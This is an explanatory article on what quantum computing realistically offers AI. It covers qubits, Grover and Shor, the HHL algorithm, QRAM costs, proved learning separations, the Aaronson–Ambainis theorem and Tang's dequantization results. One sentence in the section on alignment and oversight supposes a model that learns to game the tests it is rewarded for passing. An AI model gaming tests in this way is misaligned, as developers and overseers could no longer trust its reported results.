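# What quantum computing realistically changes for AI capabilities and alignment

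## How quantum computers work and what AI would need from them

A quantum computer stores information in the quantum states of small physical systems, such as trapped ions or superconducting circuits, and computes by changing those states. Yuri Manin, Richard Feynman and Paul Benioff suggested such machines in the early 1980s. The field stayed small until 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers efficiently. No known algorithm for ordinary ("classical") computers does that, and much of the internet's encryption depends on factoring being hard. Since then people have argued that quantum computers will transform artificial intelligence, endanger it, help people oversee it, or make it ethical. Judging these claims requires some idea of how the machines work. The popular belief that a quantum computer tries every answer at once is wrong, and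 it makes almost any speedup look plausible.

### Qubits, amplitudes and interference

The unit of quantum information is the qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, whereas a qubit is described by two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. Physicists write the state as α₀|0⟩ + α₁|1⟩ and call it a superposition when neither amplitude is zero. Nobody can observe the amplitudes directly. Measuring a qubit yields a single ordinary bit, which is 0 with probability |α₀|² and 1 with probability |α₁|². Measurement also destroys the superposition, so a qubit that has just given 0 is left in state 0.

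A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ possible outcomes and an amplitude for each, so describing forty qubits takes about 1.1 trillion amplitudes. Much of the excitement about quantum computing comes from this figure, but it should cause less excitement because a general probability distribution over n coins also takes about 2ⁿ numbers to describe, as *Quantum Computing* (de Wolf, 2019) points out.

Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so a second route to an outcome can cancel the first instead of making the outcome more likely. This is called interference, and a single qubit can show it. The Hadamard gate (a gate is an elementary operation on a few qubits) takes |0⟩ to (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ to (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it once to a qubit in state 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin toss. A second coin toss would still give a random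 result, but applying the gate twice before measuring gives 0 every time. This is because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +1/2 each, which add up to 1.

Qubits can also be entangled, which means that you can't describe them by listing a separate state for each one. In the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, neither qubit has a definite value, but measuring either one fixes the value of the other. Without entanglement, n qubits would take only 2n amplitudes to describe, and a classical computer could easily track them.

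### Why it does not try every answer

Putting n qubits into an equal superposition of all 2ⁿ inputs takes only one Hadamard gate per qubit. A quantum computer can then run a program once on the whole superposition, producing a state that pairs every input with its output. But measuring that state gives only one random input and its output. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* points out that picking a random answer doesn't require a quantum computer. A useful algorithm has to make the contributions to each wrong answer cancel and the contributions to the right one reinforce each other, and its designer has to arrange this without knowing which answer is right. Designers know how to do this for only some problems.

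A small result in *Answer Partitions and Oracle Access Determine Quantum Query Complexity* (Svozil, 2026) shows that quantum speedup depends little on the number of branches. Deutsch's problem asks whether a hidden function gives the same value on input 0 as on input 1. A classical computer must look up both values. A quantum computer needs only one lookup, provided that the lookup adds the value to a register that counts modulo 2. If the register counts modulo 3 instead, ordinary lookups return the same values and the same superposition of inputs is available, but the quantum computer also needs two lookups. The one-lookup method relies on a state of the two-valued register that turns into its own negative when 1 is added to it, and a three-valued register has no such state.

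### Limits on reading and copying

Three limits on quantum information come up often in arguments about AI. The simplest is that measurement yields few bits. Forty qubits can encode a trillion numbers in their amplitudes, but measuring the qubits gives only forty bits and destroys the state. Estimating the trillion numbers would require preparing and measuring the state a great many times.

Making spare copies first is also impossible, because no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. This result is called the no-cloning theorem, and *The Hidden Subgroup Problem*, a review of a family of quantum algorithms, gives a short proof. Quantum operations preserve the overlap between two states, a number that is 1 for identical states and 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones. If a machine copied two states with overlap x, the pairs of copies would have overlap x². So x = x², which means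 the two states must be either identical or perfectly distinguishable. Ordinary bits meet this condition, which is why classical computers can copy data freely, but quantum states in general do not.

A cleverer measurement does not help either. Holevo's 1973 bound limits n qubits to n retrievable bits, or 2n if sender and receiver already share entangled qubits. Ashwin Nayak gave a simpler version, which de Wolf proves in a few lines. If 100 random bits are encoded in 90 qubits, the chance of recovering them all is at most 2⁹⁰/2¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 1,024, the same as from storing 90 of the bits and guessing the other ten.

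Holevo's bound applies to recovering a message from a quantum state, but some uses of a quantum state don't require recovering one. De Wolf gives a case in which one party holds a vector of m numbers and another holds a division of the space into two perpendicular parts. The vector is guaranteed to lie in one of them. Sending about log₂ m qubits is enough to determine which part contains the vector. A classical message needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as the cube root of m, even if the answer is allowed to be wrong sometimes. A tiny quantum state can therefore replace a large classical record for answering one question about it, but can't be used to restore the record.

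### Grover's search and Shor's factoring

Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm applies to any problem where you can recognise a solution when you see it. In a search for one target among four items, each item's amplitude starts at 1/2. A query flips the sign of the target's amplitude, making it −1/2 and lowering the average of the four to 1/4. A second operation reflects every amplitude about this average, which takes the wrong items from 1/2 to 0 and the target from −1/2 to 1. Measurement then gives the target with certainty after a single query.

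With a trillion items, the same two operations have to run many times. Each item starts with an amplitude of one millionth, and so a probability of one in a trillion. Each early round adds about two millionths to the amplitude of the item sought. After k rounds that amplitude is sin((2k+1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N and N is the number of items. It comes closest to 1 after about (π/4)√N rounds, or about 785,000 queries for a trillion items. A classical search has to check half a trillion items on average. Stopping the quantum search halfway gives a 50% chance of success, and running twice the optimal number of rounds reduces the chance to almost zero.

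This is a quadratic speedup, and mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better than order √N queries for search that uses no structure in the problem. "Speedup" here describes how the number of steps grows with problem size, not how many times faster the machine runs. On small problems a quantum computer will usually be slower, because each of its operations takes far longer than a classical one. A fair comparison also has to use a good classical method. To find the shortest tour of 30 cities, Grover's search over all possible tours would take some three quadrillion steps, while the Bellman–Held–Karp algorithm, an old classical method, takes about a billion steps multiplied by a modest factor.

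Shor's algorithm gives a much larger speedup, but on a much narrower problem. To factor a number N, it picks a random x and uses the remainders when 1, x, x², x³ and so on are divided by N. These repeat with some period r. For N = 15 and x = 7, the remainders are 1, 7, 4, 13 and then 1 again, so r = 4. Halfway through the period, 7² has remainder 4, and the numbers just below and above that remainder, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. The same method works with probability at least one half for any odd N that is not a power of a prime, so repeating it with a new x soon succeeds.

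The only hard step is finding r, which can be astronomically large when N is large. The quantum computer makes a superposition of exponents, computes the remainder for each, and measures the remainder. This leaves a superposition of exponents spaced exactly r apart. A quantum Fourier transform then makes the amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except at values that reveal the spacing, and ordinary arithmetic recovers r from the measured value. The number of steps grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of digits in N, while the time taken by the best known classical methods grows faster than any power of that number of digits. The limit on readout isn't a problem here because the answer is one short number.

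### BPP, BQP and classical simulation

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer with random bits can solve efficiently, meaning in time polynomial in the length of the input, with an error probability of at most 1/3. The 1/3 is arbitrary, because repeating the computation and taking the majority answer soon makes errors rare. BQP is the equivalent class for quantum computers. It contains BPP, and most researchers believe that it is larger, with factoring as the leading candidate for a problem in BQP but not in BPP. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle one of the main open problems of computer science by showing that some problems can be solved with polynomial memory but not in polynomial time.

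Proofs of exponential quantum speedup therefore tend to rely on an unproved assumption or measure something other than total running time. Often they measure query complexity, which is the number of times an algorithm must read its input, ignoring all other work. De Wolf warns that an exponential gap in query complexity does not by itself imply an exponential gap in running time.

A classical computer can simulate any quantum computation, given enough time. It adds up the contributions of all the routes to an outcome one by one, reusing the same memory for each, so the memory needed stays modest while the time grows exponentially. A quantum computer therefore can't compute anything that a classical one couldn't in principle, but it can change how long a computation takes.

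### Physical and logical qubits

All the algorithms described so far assume perfect qubits. Real qubits leak information to their surroundings, which has the effect of an unwanted measurement. If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a run of 5,000 operations has less than a 1% chance of finishing without an error. Error correction spreads the state of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, the noisy devices in the hardware. No-cloning rules out plain backup copies, so the codes use entanglement and measurements that reveal errors without revealing the data. According to Quanta Magazine, one logical qubit may take dozens to thousands of physical ones.

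A quantum computer is fault-tolerant when it corrects errors faster than they build up. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or showed in 1996 that this is possible with moderate overhead once the error rate falls below a threshold. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Preskill, 2025) estimates that machines of that year could run thousands of two-qubit operations, and that wide commercial use would require billions or trillions. Qubit counts mean little unless we know which kind of qubit they refer to. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take slightly more than 4,096 perfect qubits or, by an estimate Preskill cites, just under a million physical ones.

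### What AI would need

A modern AI system is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are called weights. In the transformer, the design behind large language models, most of the work is multiplying vectors that represent pieces of text (tokens) by large dense matrices, which have few zeros to skip. Training runs text through the network, scores its predictions, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token for training and two for running the finished model. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

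Training a neural network is a poor fit for a quantum computer. The training data are classical and plentiful, and *When Quantum Meets AI* (Hur, 2026) notes that loading them into quantum states can dominate the total running time. Training also produces billions of weights, which all have to be read out. The backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass, but the no-cloning theorem forbids copying those results if they are unknown quantum states. Neural networks also apply nonlinear functions between layers, whereas quantum gates act linearly on amplitudes. A quantum computer can run any classical program gate by gate, so it could train a network in the ordinary way, but it would offer no speedup and cost far more.

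Hur splits a model's error into three parts, which come from the limited range of functions the model can express, the limited data it learns from, and the training procedure's failure to find the best fit to that data. A quantum method could still, in principle, reduce any of them. The loading problem also disappears when the data are already quantum states, from a physical experiment or another quantum computer.

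Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Oversight means having people or other systems check and correct what it does. Faster computing would not obviously improve either. If a developer rewards a model for passing tests and it learns to game them, a faster computer will produce the same result sooner. But some parts of oversight are computing problems, such as confirming that a remote machine ran the program its operator reported, or keeping a model's weights secret.

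That leaves some fairly concrete questions:

- Do the proved quantum speedups for learning apply to ordinary text and images, or only to data in some special form?
- Do they survive when a classical algorithm gets comparable access to the data?
- At what problem size would a surviving speedup repay the extra cost of quantum operations, and when could anyone build a machine that large?
- Which protections of AI systems would a quantum computer break, and what could it verify that classical methods cannot?
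- Does any of this affect what an AI system is trying to do, or only how fast it does it?

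## Proved quantum speedups for machine learning and their conditions

Much of machine learning is linear algebra. Fitting a straight-line model to data, for instance, means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each feature. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) describes a quantum algorithm, known as HHL, whose running time grows with the logarithm of the number of equations rather than with the number itself. HHL led to quantum methods for clustering, classification and data fitting, and to many of the claims that quantum computers will speed up machine learning exponentially. The proof is sound, but it covers a narrower task than solving equations in the usual sense.

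### The HHL algorithm

The system is Ax = b, where the N × N matrix A and the vector b are known and x is the vector of unknowns. If A is symmetric, it has N special directions, called eigenvectors. Multiplying an eigenvector uⱼ by A only rescales it by a number λⱼ, its eigenvalue. If b is the combination Σβⱼuⱼ, the solution is Σ(βⱼ/λⱼ)uⱼ. Solving the system therefore means dividing each part of b by the matching eigenvalue, which HHL does without writing the eigenvectors down.

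1. Load b. The computer prepares log₂N qubits in the state Σbᵢ|i⟩, so that each entry of b becomes an amplitude.
2. Estimate the eigenvalues. The computer applies the operation e^(iAt) for a superposition of times t. This makes each eigenvector's amplitude rotate at a rate set by its eigenvalue. A quantum Fourier transform, the tool that finds the period in Shor's algorithm, turns the rate into a number in a second register. The state is now close to Σβⱼ|uⱼ⟩|λⱼ⟩.
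3. Invert them. The computer rotates an extra qubit until its amplitude for outcome 1 is C/λⱼ, where C is a constant small enough to keep every amplitude at or below 1. It then runs step 2 backwards to clear the second register.
4. Measure. If the extra qubit gives 1, the remaining qubits are in a state |x⟩ whose amplitudes are proportional to the solution. If it gives 0, the run has failed. A further measurement on |x⟩ yields some property of the solution.

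Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1/2, and the vector b has equal parts along both eigenvectors. With C = 1/2, the extra qubit's amplitudes for outcome 1 are 1/2 and 1, so a successful run leaves the second part twice as large as the first, as the solution requires. The probability of success is 5/8.

The chance of success is lower when the eigenvalues are more widely spread. It can fall to about 1/κ², where the condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest in absolute value. A generalisation of Grover's search reduces the number of repetitions to about κ. If each row of A has at most s nonzero entries and the state may have an error of ε, the total time is of order log(N)s²κ²/ε. The conjugate gradient method, a standard classical algorithm, takes about Ns√κ log(1/ε) when all the eigenvalues are positive. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations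 with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) later reduced the 1/ε in the time for preparing |x⟩ to a power of log(1/ε).

A classical algorithm is unlikely to match HHL in every case. Harrow and colleagues showed how to write any quantum computation on n qubits as a system of roughly 2ⁿ equations, so a classical method with a similar running time could efficiently simulate every quantum computer. This is good evidence that the speedup is real for some systems of equations. But those systems are very artificial, and the speedup arguably comes from the encoded computation, such as Shor's algorithm, rather than from HHL.

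### Four conditions and a billion unknowns

Scott Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* lists four conditions for HHL: b must load quickly, the matrix must be sparse or otherwise easy to apply, its condition number must be small, and a few measurements must be enough to answer the question about x.

The table applies the running-time formulas for HHL and conjugate gradient to a system with 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) unknowns, ten nonzero entries in each row of A, κ = 100 and an allowed error of 1%. Thirty qubits are enough to hold b or x. For HHL, the table uses Aaronson's formula of roughly log(N)κs/ε, which is somewhat better than the original bound. The comparison ignores constant factors and the slowness of quantum operations.

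| Case | HHL steps | Classical steps |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 3 million | 500 billion |
| Gates must write in an arbitrary b | 100 billion | 500 billion |
| A has no zeros | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| κ is as large as N | 3 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| The user wants every unknown | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 500 billion |

Loading an arbitrary vector takes many gates because the vector has no pattern to exploit. *From Bits to Qubits* (Zhang, Rattew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known method for preparing an arbitrary n-qubit state uses about (11/12)2ⁿ two-qubit gates, or 984 million for thirty qubits. HHL needs a fresh copy of the state in each of its hundred or so repetitions. Extra qubits save time by allowing many of these gates to run at once, but the gates are still needed.

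Some inputs avoid this overhead because the computer can calculate them. Aaronson's example is a 2014 algorithm for counting holes in a cloud of n data points. It takes only the n(n − 1)/2 distances between the points as input and uses them to build a superposition over up to 2ⁿ geometric pieces. It can still take exponential time if few of the possible pieces are present.

HHL loses its exponential speedup when the matrix is dense, because its running time then grows in proportion to N. A dense matrix increases the classical running time by the same factor, so the ratio in the table stays at about 160,000, but the speedup is only quadratic and HHL needs quick access to 10¹⁸ stored entries. This matters for AI because the matrices in a transformer are dense.

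A large condition number shrinks the ratio to about 50, which slower quantum operations could easily cancel. Classical programmers often multiply both sides of the equations by a second matrix that brings the eigenvalues closer together. This can also help HHL, but no method removes the problem in every case. Harrow and colleagues proved that if a quantum algorithm's running time always grew more slowly than the condition number, quantum computers could efficiently solve every problem that a classical computer can solve with polynomial memory, which hardly anyone believes.

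The last row of the table is the least favorable. Because of the limit on readout, finding even one particular entry of x generally takes about N runs. A user can learn a summary of x, such as the locations of unusually large entries, in far fewer runs. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives a simple example in which every entry of x is 1 or −1 and the user estimates what fraction are −1.

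A linear model's prediction is a single number computed from the weights x, so a user could in principle get predictions without reading out the weights themselves. But measurement destroys the quantum state, so each prediction would require running the algorithm again. A classical computer solves the system once and can reuse the answer for every prediction.

Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse tried to meet all four conditions for one practical problem, calculating how smooth objects scatter radio waves. They could compute b from a formula, the matrix was sparse, the condition number seemed to stay bounded, and they wanted only a summary of the solution. Aaronson notes that they still could not rule out an equally fast classical algorithm for such a restricted problem.

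### The case against cheap QRAM

Text, images and purchase records can't be computed from a formula, so quantum learning algorithms usually have to look them up. Their designers assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which stores ordinary bits and maps |i⟩|0⟩ to |i⟩|xᵢ⟩, where xᵢ is the value at address i. Given a superposition of addresses, it returns the corresponding values in superposition. Many papers count each lookup as a single step that uses few resources.

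Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, argue that quantum random access memory (QRAM) would take substantial resources to operate. In a simple model of ordinary memory, a tree of about a billion switches leads to a billion cells. A request for one cell passes through thirty switches, and the rest do nothing. A superposition of addresses may involve any of the switches. The controller can't check which ones without measuring the address, which would destroy the superposition, so it has to operate them all. Jaques and Rattew point out that "doing everything at once", usually a mistaken description of quantum computing, is close to the truth for QRAM.

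In most quantum hardware, a gate is an action, such as a laser pulse, rather than a fixed component. Error correction also needs roughly one classical processor for every few qubits. Jaques and Rattew call a QRAM active if the outside control it needs grows in proportion to its size. An active QRAM with a billion cells would need about a billion small processors, and those processors could work on the original problem instead.

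Jaques and Rattew make this comparison for a broad family of matrix problems, including solving linear equations, in which the task is to apply a degree-k polynomial of a matrix to a vector. Any general quantum method needs at least about k QRAM lookups. The classical processors, working in parallel, need about k matrix-vector multiplications, each taking about as long as one lookup. The quantum advantage therefore disappears as the problem grows, except for sparse matrices in a model where wires are costly but signals travel instantly. Jaques and Rattew consider that model the least realistic of the three they study.

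This argument would not apply to a passive QRAM, which a query would pass through without further control, as light passes through a lens. But without that control, active error correction would be impossible, so the device's parts would need error rates of around one in N or lower. The device would also have to exchange data with logical qubits, which are protected by an error-correcting code that it does not use. Jaques and Rattew examined every proposal they could find and concluded that each fell short in at least one way.

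Their energy figures are less convincing than the objections about noise and control. They estimate that a lookup in a memory of 2⁵⁰ bits would dissipate about a kilojoule if it lost one visible photon's energy per stored bit. But a visible photon carries roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the total would be less than a millijoule.

The size of the memory also matters. Quantum programs for factoring and chemistry already use lookup tables of roughly 2¹⁵ to 2²⁵ bits, built from ordinary gates, and keep their advantage over classical methods even when all those gates are counted. Jaques and Rattew accept that engineers might overcome the difficulties for memories of up to about 2³⁰ bits. A training set of ten trillion tokens at two bytes each takes about 2⁴⁷ bits. Zhang and colleagues, whose review shares an author with the critique, see some hope in "bucket-brigade" designs, in which errors spread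 less than one would expect. But connecting such a noisy memory to a fault-tolerant computer remains an open problem.

### A learning problem made from discrete logarithms

One way around the loading problem is to use data points that are short but hard to classify. *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (Liu, Arunachalam and Temme, 2020) does this with the discrete logarithm, a problem from cryptography. For a prime p and a number g whose powers leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1 when divided by p, the discrete logarithm of x is the exponent y for which gʸ leaves remainder x. Computing powers is easy, but when p is large, the only known efficient way to recover the exponent is with a quantum algorithm such as Shor's.

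With p = 11 and g = 2, the exponents 0 to 4 give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 5, and the exponents 5 to 9 give 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. If the first group is labelled "plus" and the second "minus", then 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 are plus, and 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10 are minus. It is hard to find a rule from these numbers alone, but taking logarithms turns them back into the exponents 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The learning problem works the same way with a huge prime, and the learner has to find where the plus half begins.

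The quantum learner uses a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between data points. As *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026) explains, the learner uses Shor's algorithm as a subroutine to encode information about each point's logarithm in a quantum state. States for points with nearby logarithms overlap strongly, so a standard classifier can separate the two halves. Liu and colleagues proved that this method reaches high accuracy in polynomial time, and that no efficient classical algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing if the discrete logarithm is hard for classical computers. A classical method that guessed the right half slightly better than chance could be turned into one that computes the logarithm itself.

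No one has proved that assumption, although much of today's cryptography relies on it. I would trust the separation about as much as I trust that cryptography. The separation is less clearly relevant to AI, because Liu and colleagues chose a labelling rule that Shor's algorithm could uncover, and there is no reason to expect such a rule in photographs or prose.

Later separations rest on a broader assumption. *Classical Hardness of Learning Functions of Hamiltonians* (2026) cites a separation by Molteni, Gyurik and Dunjko for learning to predict an unknown measurement on quantum systems. Their result assumes that BQP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve efficiently given one fixed hint for each input length. Training examples can act as such a hint, so a function that is hard to compute from scratch may still be easy to learn from examples.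 Ordinary hardness is therefore not enough to prove a separation in learning.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Period finding, discrete logarithms and other famous sources of exponential speedup all involve inputs with a hidden mathematical pattern. Aaronson suggested in a 2008 lecture that this was not a coincidence, and he and Andris Ambainis later reduced the idea to a conjecture about polynomials. Turturean proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (November 2026).

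The theorem concerns query complexity for inputs that are strings of 0s and 1s. Turturean's result implies that for any quantum algorithm that makes T queries and then answers yes or no, a classical algorithm can estimate the probability of a yes to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. This takes at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ classical queries. For fixed ε and δ, this bound is polynomial in T, so on most inputs a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer queries than a classical one.

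The proof uses the fact that a quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes after T queries is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. A bit's influence is how much flipping it changes the polynomial's value on average. Turturean proved that every such polynomial has a bit with substantial influence unless the polynomial is nearly constant. The classical algorithm reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value, and repeats until the remaining bits hardly matter. Earlier general lower bounds on the influence shrank exponentially with the degree, which would have allowed the number of classical reads to grow exponentially.

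To find the influential bit, the proof assigns a weight to each bit of each input, so that flipping any set of bits changes the polynomial by at most the sum of those bits' weights. For a polynomial of degree d, weights with a total of order d² are always enough. Turturean's main new inequality shows that a function with such small total weights must have an influential bit.

AI models produced the mathematics. Turturean built a research system at Physical Superintelligence and ran it with instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the system found a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem about polynomials. The step from polynomials to quantum algorithms comes from earlier work by Aaronson and Ambainis.

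Four days after Turturean's proof appeared, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) published a much shorter one, with a much better bound, in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had worked on the problem with ChatGPT for four months and lacked one ingredient, which a special case of Turturean's inequality supplied. For ten quantum queries and tolerances of one tenth, Turturean's formula allows about 7 × 10³⁴ classical queries, far more than the number of bits in any real input. For a yes-or-no problem that takes Q quantum queries, the shorter proof gives a bound of order Q⁶/(εδ)², where δ is the fraction of all inputs on which the problem is defined and ε is the fraction of those that the classical algorithm may get wrong. With Q = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about ten billion times an unspecified constant.

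The theorem limits the number of reads, not the running time. A classical computer can read all 2,048 bits of a number almost instantly, but factoring the number still takes an impractically long time. The theorem does not make factoring easier, so it does not rule out the speedup from Shor's algorithm.

It also applies only to yes-or-no questions. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the corresponding claim for search problems is false. Yamakawa and Zhandry found a search problem on a random function that takes polynomially many quantum queries but exponentially many classical ones.

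*Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) extends the simulation from uniformly random strings to some other inputs, such as independent bits that are more often 0 than 1. Images and text fall outside these results because neighbouring pixels and words are strongly related. An exponential reduction in reads on such data would have to exploit their structure, and nobody has shown that their structure allows this.

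### From proofs to useful AI

The relevance of a proved quantum speedup depends on the task and on the classical algorithms it is compared with. Several algorithms based on HHL lost their exponential advantage when researchers gave classical algorithms comparable access to the data, a process called dequantization. Relevance also depends on which resource is compared. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026), for example, proves an advantage in memory.

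According to *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (2025), a quantum model generally offers no advantage if a classical computer can both train and evaluate it, because the classical computer can then reproduce every step of the learning. An advantage requires a model that represents functions in BQP but outside P/poly. Predicting the next word of a text does not seem to be such a function, since classical networks already do it well, but a smaller gain in accuracy or training efficiency is still possible.

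A quantum learning method could be useful even without a proved speedup, just as neural networks became useful long before anyone could explain mathematically why they generalise so well. Testing this would require experiments that compare quantum methods with well-tuned classical ones on ordinary data.

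## Classical algorithms that remove claimed quantum speedups

For about two years, quantum machine learning had an example that seemed to avoid the usual objections about loading data and reading out answers. *Quantum Recommendation Systems* (Kerenidis and Prakash, 2016) described a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers. A shop's records form a matrix with a row for each of m users and a column for each of n products. The algorithm assumes that this matrix is close to one of low rank k, meaning that mixtures of k basic taste profiles account for most of what users like. It runs in time polynomial in k and log(mn), while the known classical methods took time polynomial in m and n. The paper included a data structure for loading the records, and readout is quick because the output is a single product.

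In *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), John Preskill welcomed the quantum algorithm for recommendation systems as a significant speedup for a real application, but warned that nobody had a convincing argument that classical computers could not match it. Ewin Tang looked for such an argument and instead found a classical algorithm with essentially the same quality guarantee and only a polynomial slowdown, described in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018). It was the first dequantization, and it works because the classical algorithm gets the same access to the data as the quantum one.

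### Sample-and-query access

Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm has to prepare states whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of a vector. To make this fast, they store the squares of the entries in a binary tree. For the vector x = (3, 4), the bottom of the tree holds 9 and 16 (along with the signs of the entries) and the top holds their sum, 25. The tree for a vector with a billion entries has about thirty levels. For a matrix, they use one tree for each row and another for the squared lengths of the rows.

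Tang noticed that a classical computer can use the same tree to draw entries at random. It starts at the top and, at each fork, takes a branch with probability proportional to the number stored on that branch. Index i is drawn with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector, 5 in this example. Measuring the quantum state would give the same distribution.

An algorithm has sample-and-query access to a vector if it can quickly read any entry, draw an index with probability proportional to the square of its entry, and look up the vector's length. Drawing indices this way, known as length-squared sampling, can find large entries much faster than reading can. If a vector has a billion entries and one of them accounts for nearly all of its length, finding that entry by reading takes about half a billion reads on average, but a single draw will almost certainly find it.

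Tang's method for estimating inner products shows how this helps. The inner product of x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2) is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. The estimator draws an index i with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖² and computes ‖x‖²yᵢ/xᵢ. Index 1 has probability 9/25 and gives 25 × 1/3 = 25/3. Index 2 has probability 16/25 and gives 25 × 2/4 = 12.5. The probability-weighted average is 3 + 8 = 11, the true value.

Averaging more draws makes the estimate more precise. Reducing the error to 1% of the product of the two vectors' lengths takes on the order of 10,000 draws, however many entries the vectors have. A quantum computer can do the same job with roughly the square root of that number, a useful gain but far from an exponential one. This tolerance is loose for nearly perpendicular vectors, because their inner product is much smaller than the product of their lengths.

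### Tang's algorithm step by step

The algorithm relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of patterns. In the shop's matrix, each pattern combines a taste profile (a weighting of the products) with a weighting of the users, and its singular value measures its strength. Keeping only the patterns with singular values above a threshold σ produces a low-rank approximation. Decomposing the whole matrix requires reading all of it, so Tang adapted a 1998 method by Frieze, Kannan and Vempala that works from a small sample.

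1. Sample some rows. The algorithm draws q users with probability proportional to the squared lengths of their rows. It rescales these rows to equal length, which compensates for the long ones coming up more often.
2. Sample some columns. It repeatedly picks one of those q rows at random and draws a product from it by length-squared sampling. The chosen rows and columns, suitably rescaled, form a q × q matrix called a sketch. The size q depends on the rank and the accuracy required, but not on the number of users or products.
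3. Decompose the sketch. An ordinary singular value decomposition takes about q³ steps. It gives approximate singular values for the full matrix and a recipe for building each taste profile out of the sampled rows. The algorithm never writes the profiles out, since each has n entries.
4. Describe the user. To serve a particular user, it estimates the inner product of that user's row with each sampled row. Multiplying the results by a small matrix from step 3 gives one weight per sampled row. The weighted sum of the sampled rows approximates the user's row in the low-rank matrix.
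5. Draw a product. The algorithm draws one entry from this weighted sum by length-squared sampling, and that product is the recommendation.

Step 5 has to work without computing the whole sum, so the algorithm picks one of the sampled rows, draws a product from it, and then decides whether to keep that product. If there are only two sampled rows, and they contribute 3 and 4 to a product's total, the algorithm keeps the product with probability (3 + 4)²/(2 × (3² + 4²)), or 49/50. If the contributions are 3 and −3, they cancel, and the algorithm always rejects the product and tries again. A quantum computer gets this cancellation from interference. The classical algorithm has to reject draws instead, so it slows down when the sampled rows mostly cancel one another.

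Tang's first bound on the running time was polynomial, but it grows as (‖A‖_F/σ)²⁴/ε¹², where ε is the error and the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The square of ‖A‖_F/σ is an upper limit on the rank of the approximation. With a rank limit of 10 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 10²⁴ steps before some further factors. The bound was enough to disprove the exponential speedup, but running an algorithm for that many steps would be impractical.

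The speedup also applied to a problem that few shops have, because both the quantum and the classical algorithm assume that the shop already knows a constant fraction of all its users' preferences. Tang calls this assumption impractical, and standard methods provably work with far less data.

### How large a gap remains

The same techniques soon removed other claimed speedups. *Quantum principal component analysis only achieves an exponential speedup...* (Tang, 2018) dequantizes both a method for finding the directions in which a data set varies most and a clustering method that measures the distance from a new point to the centre of a group. For clustering, the classical running time is only about the square of the quantum one.

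Chia, Gilyén and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning*, traced all these results to one fact about multiplying matrices. The product of two tall matrices is a sum with one term per row. Length-squared sampling can approximate this sum from a few terms, and the number needed does not depend on the size of the matrices. They used this to dequantize support vector machines (a classic classification method), regression and several other techniques, provided the data have low rank and are stored in the tree structure.

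Researchers are still dequantizing quantum algorithms. *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (Isogai et al., 2026) dequantizes a quantum method for choosing the random features of a learning model. Earlier techniques did not apply because the input lacks the sampling access they need.

These results rule out exponential speedups but leave room for large polynomial ones. According to the abstract of *An improved quantum-inspired algorithm for linear regression* (Gilyén, Song and Tang, 2020), quantum computers can achieve "at most a factor-of-12 speedup" for regression on data in this structure. The 12 is an exponent, so if the quantum algorithm takes 10 steps, the classical one may take 10¹², plus more steps for greater accuracy. The body of the paper describes the result as narrowing the separation "from 1-to-28 to 1-to-12". The improvement came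 from stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. Each step samples one row and a few of its entries, estimates which change would reduce the error, and makes a small change in that direction.

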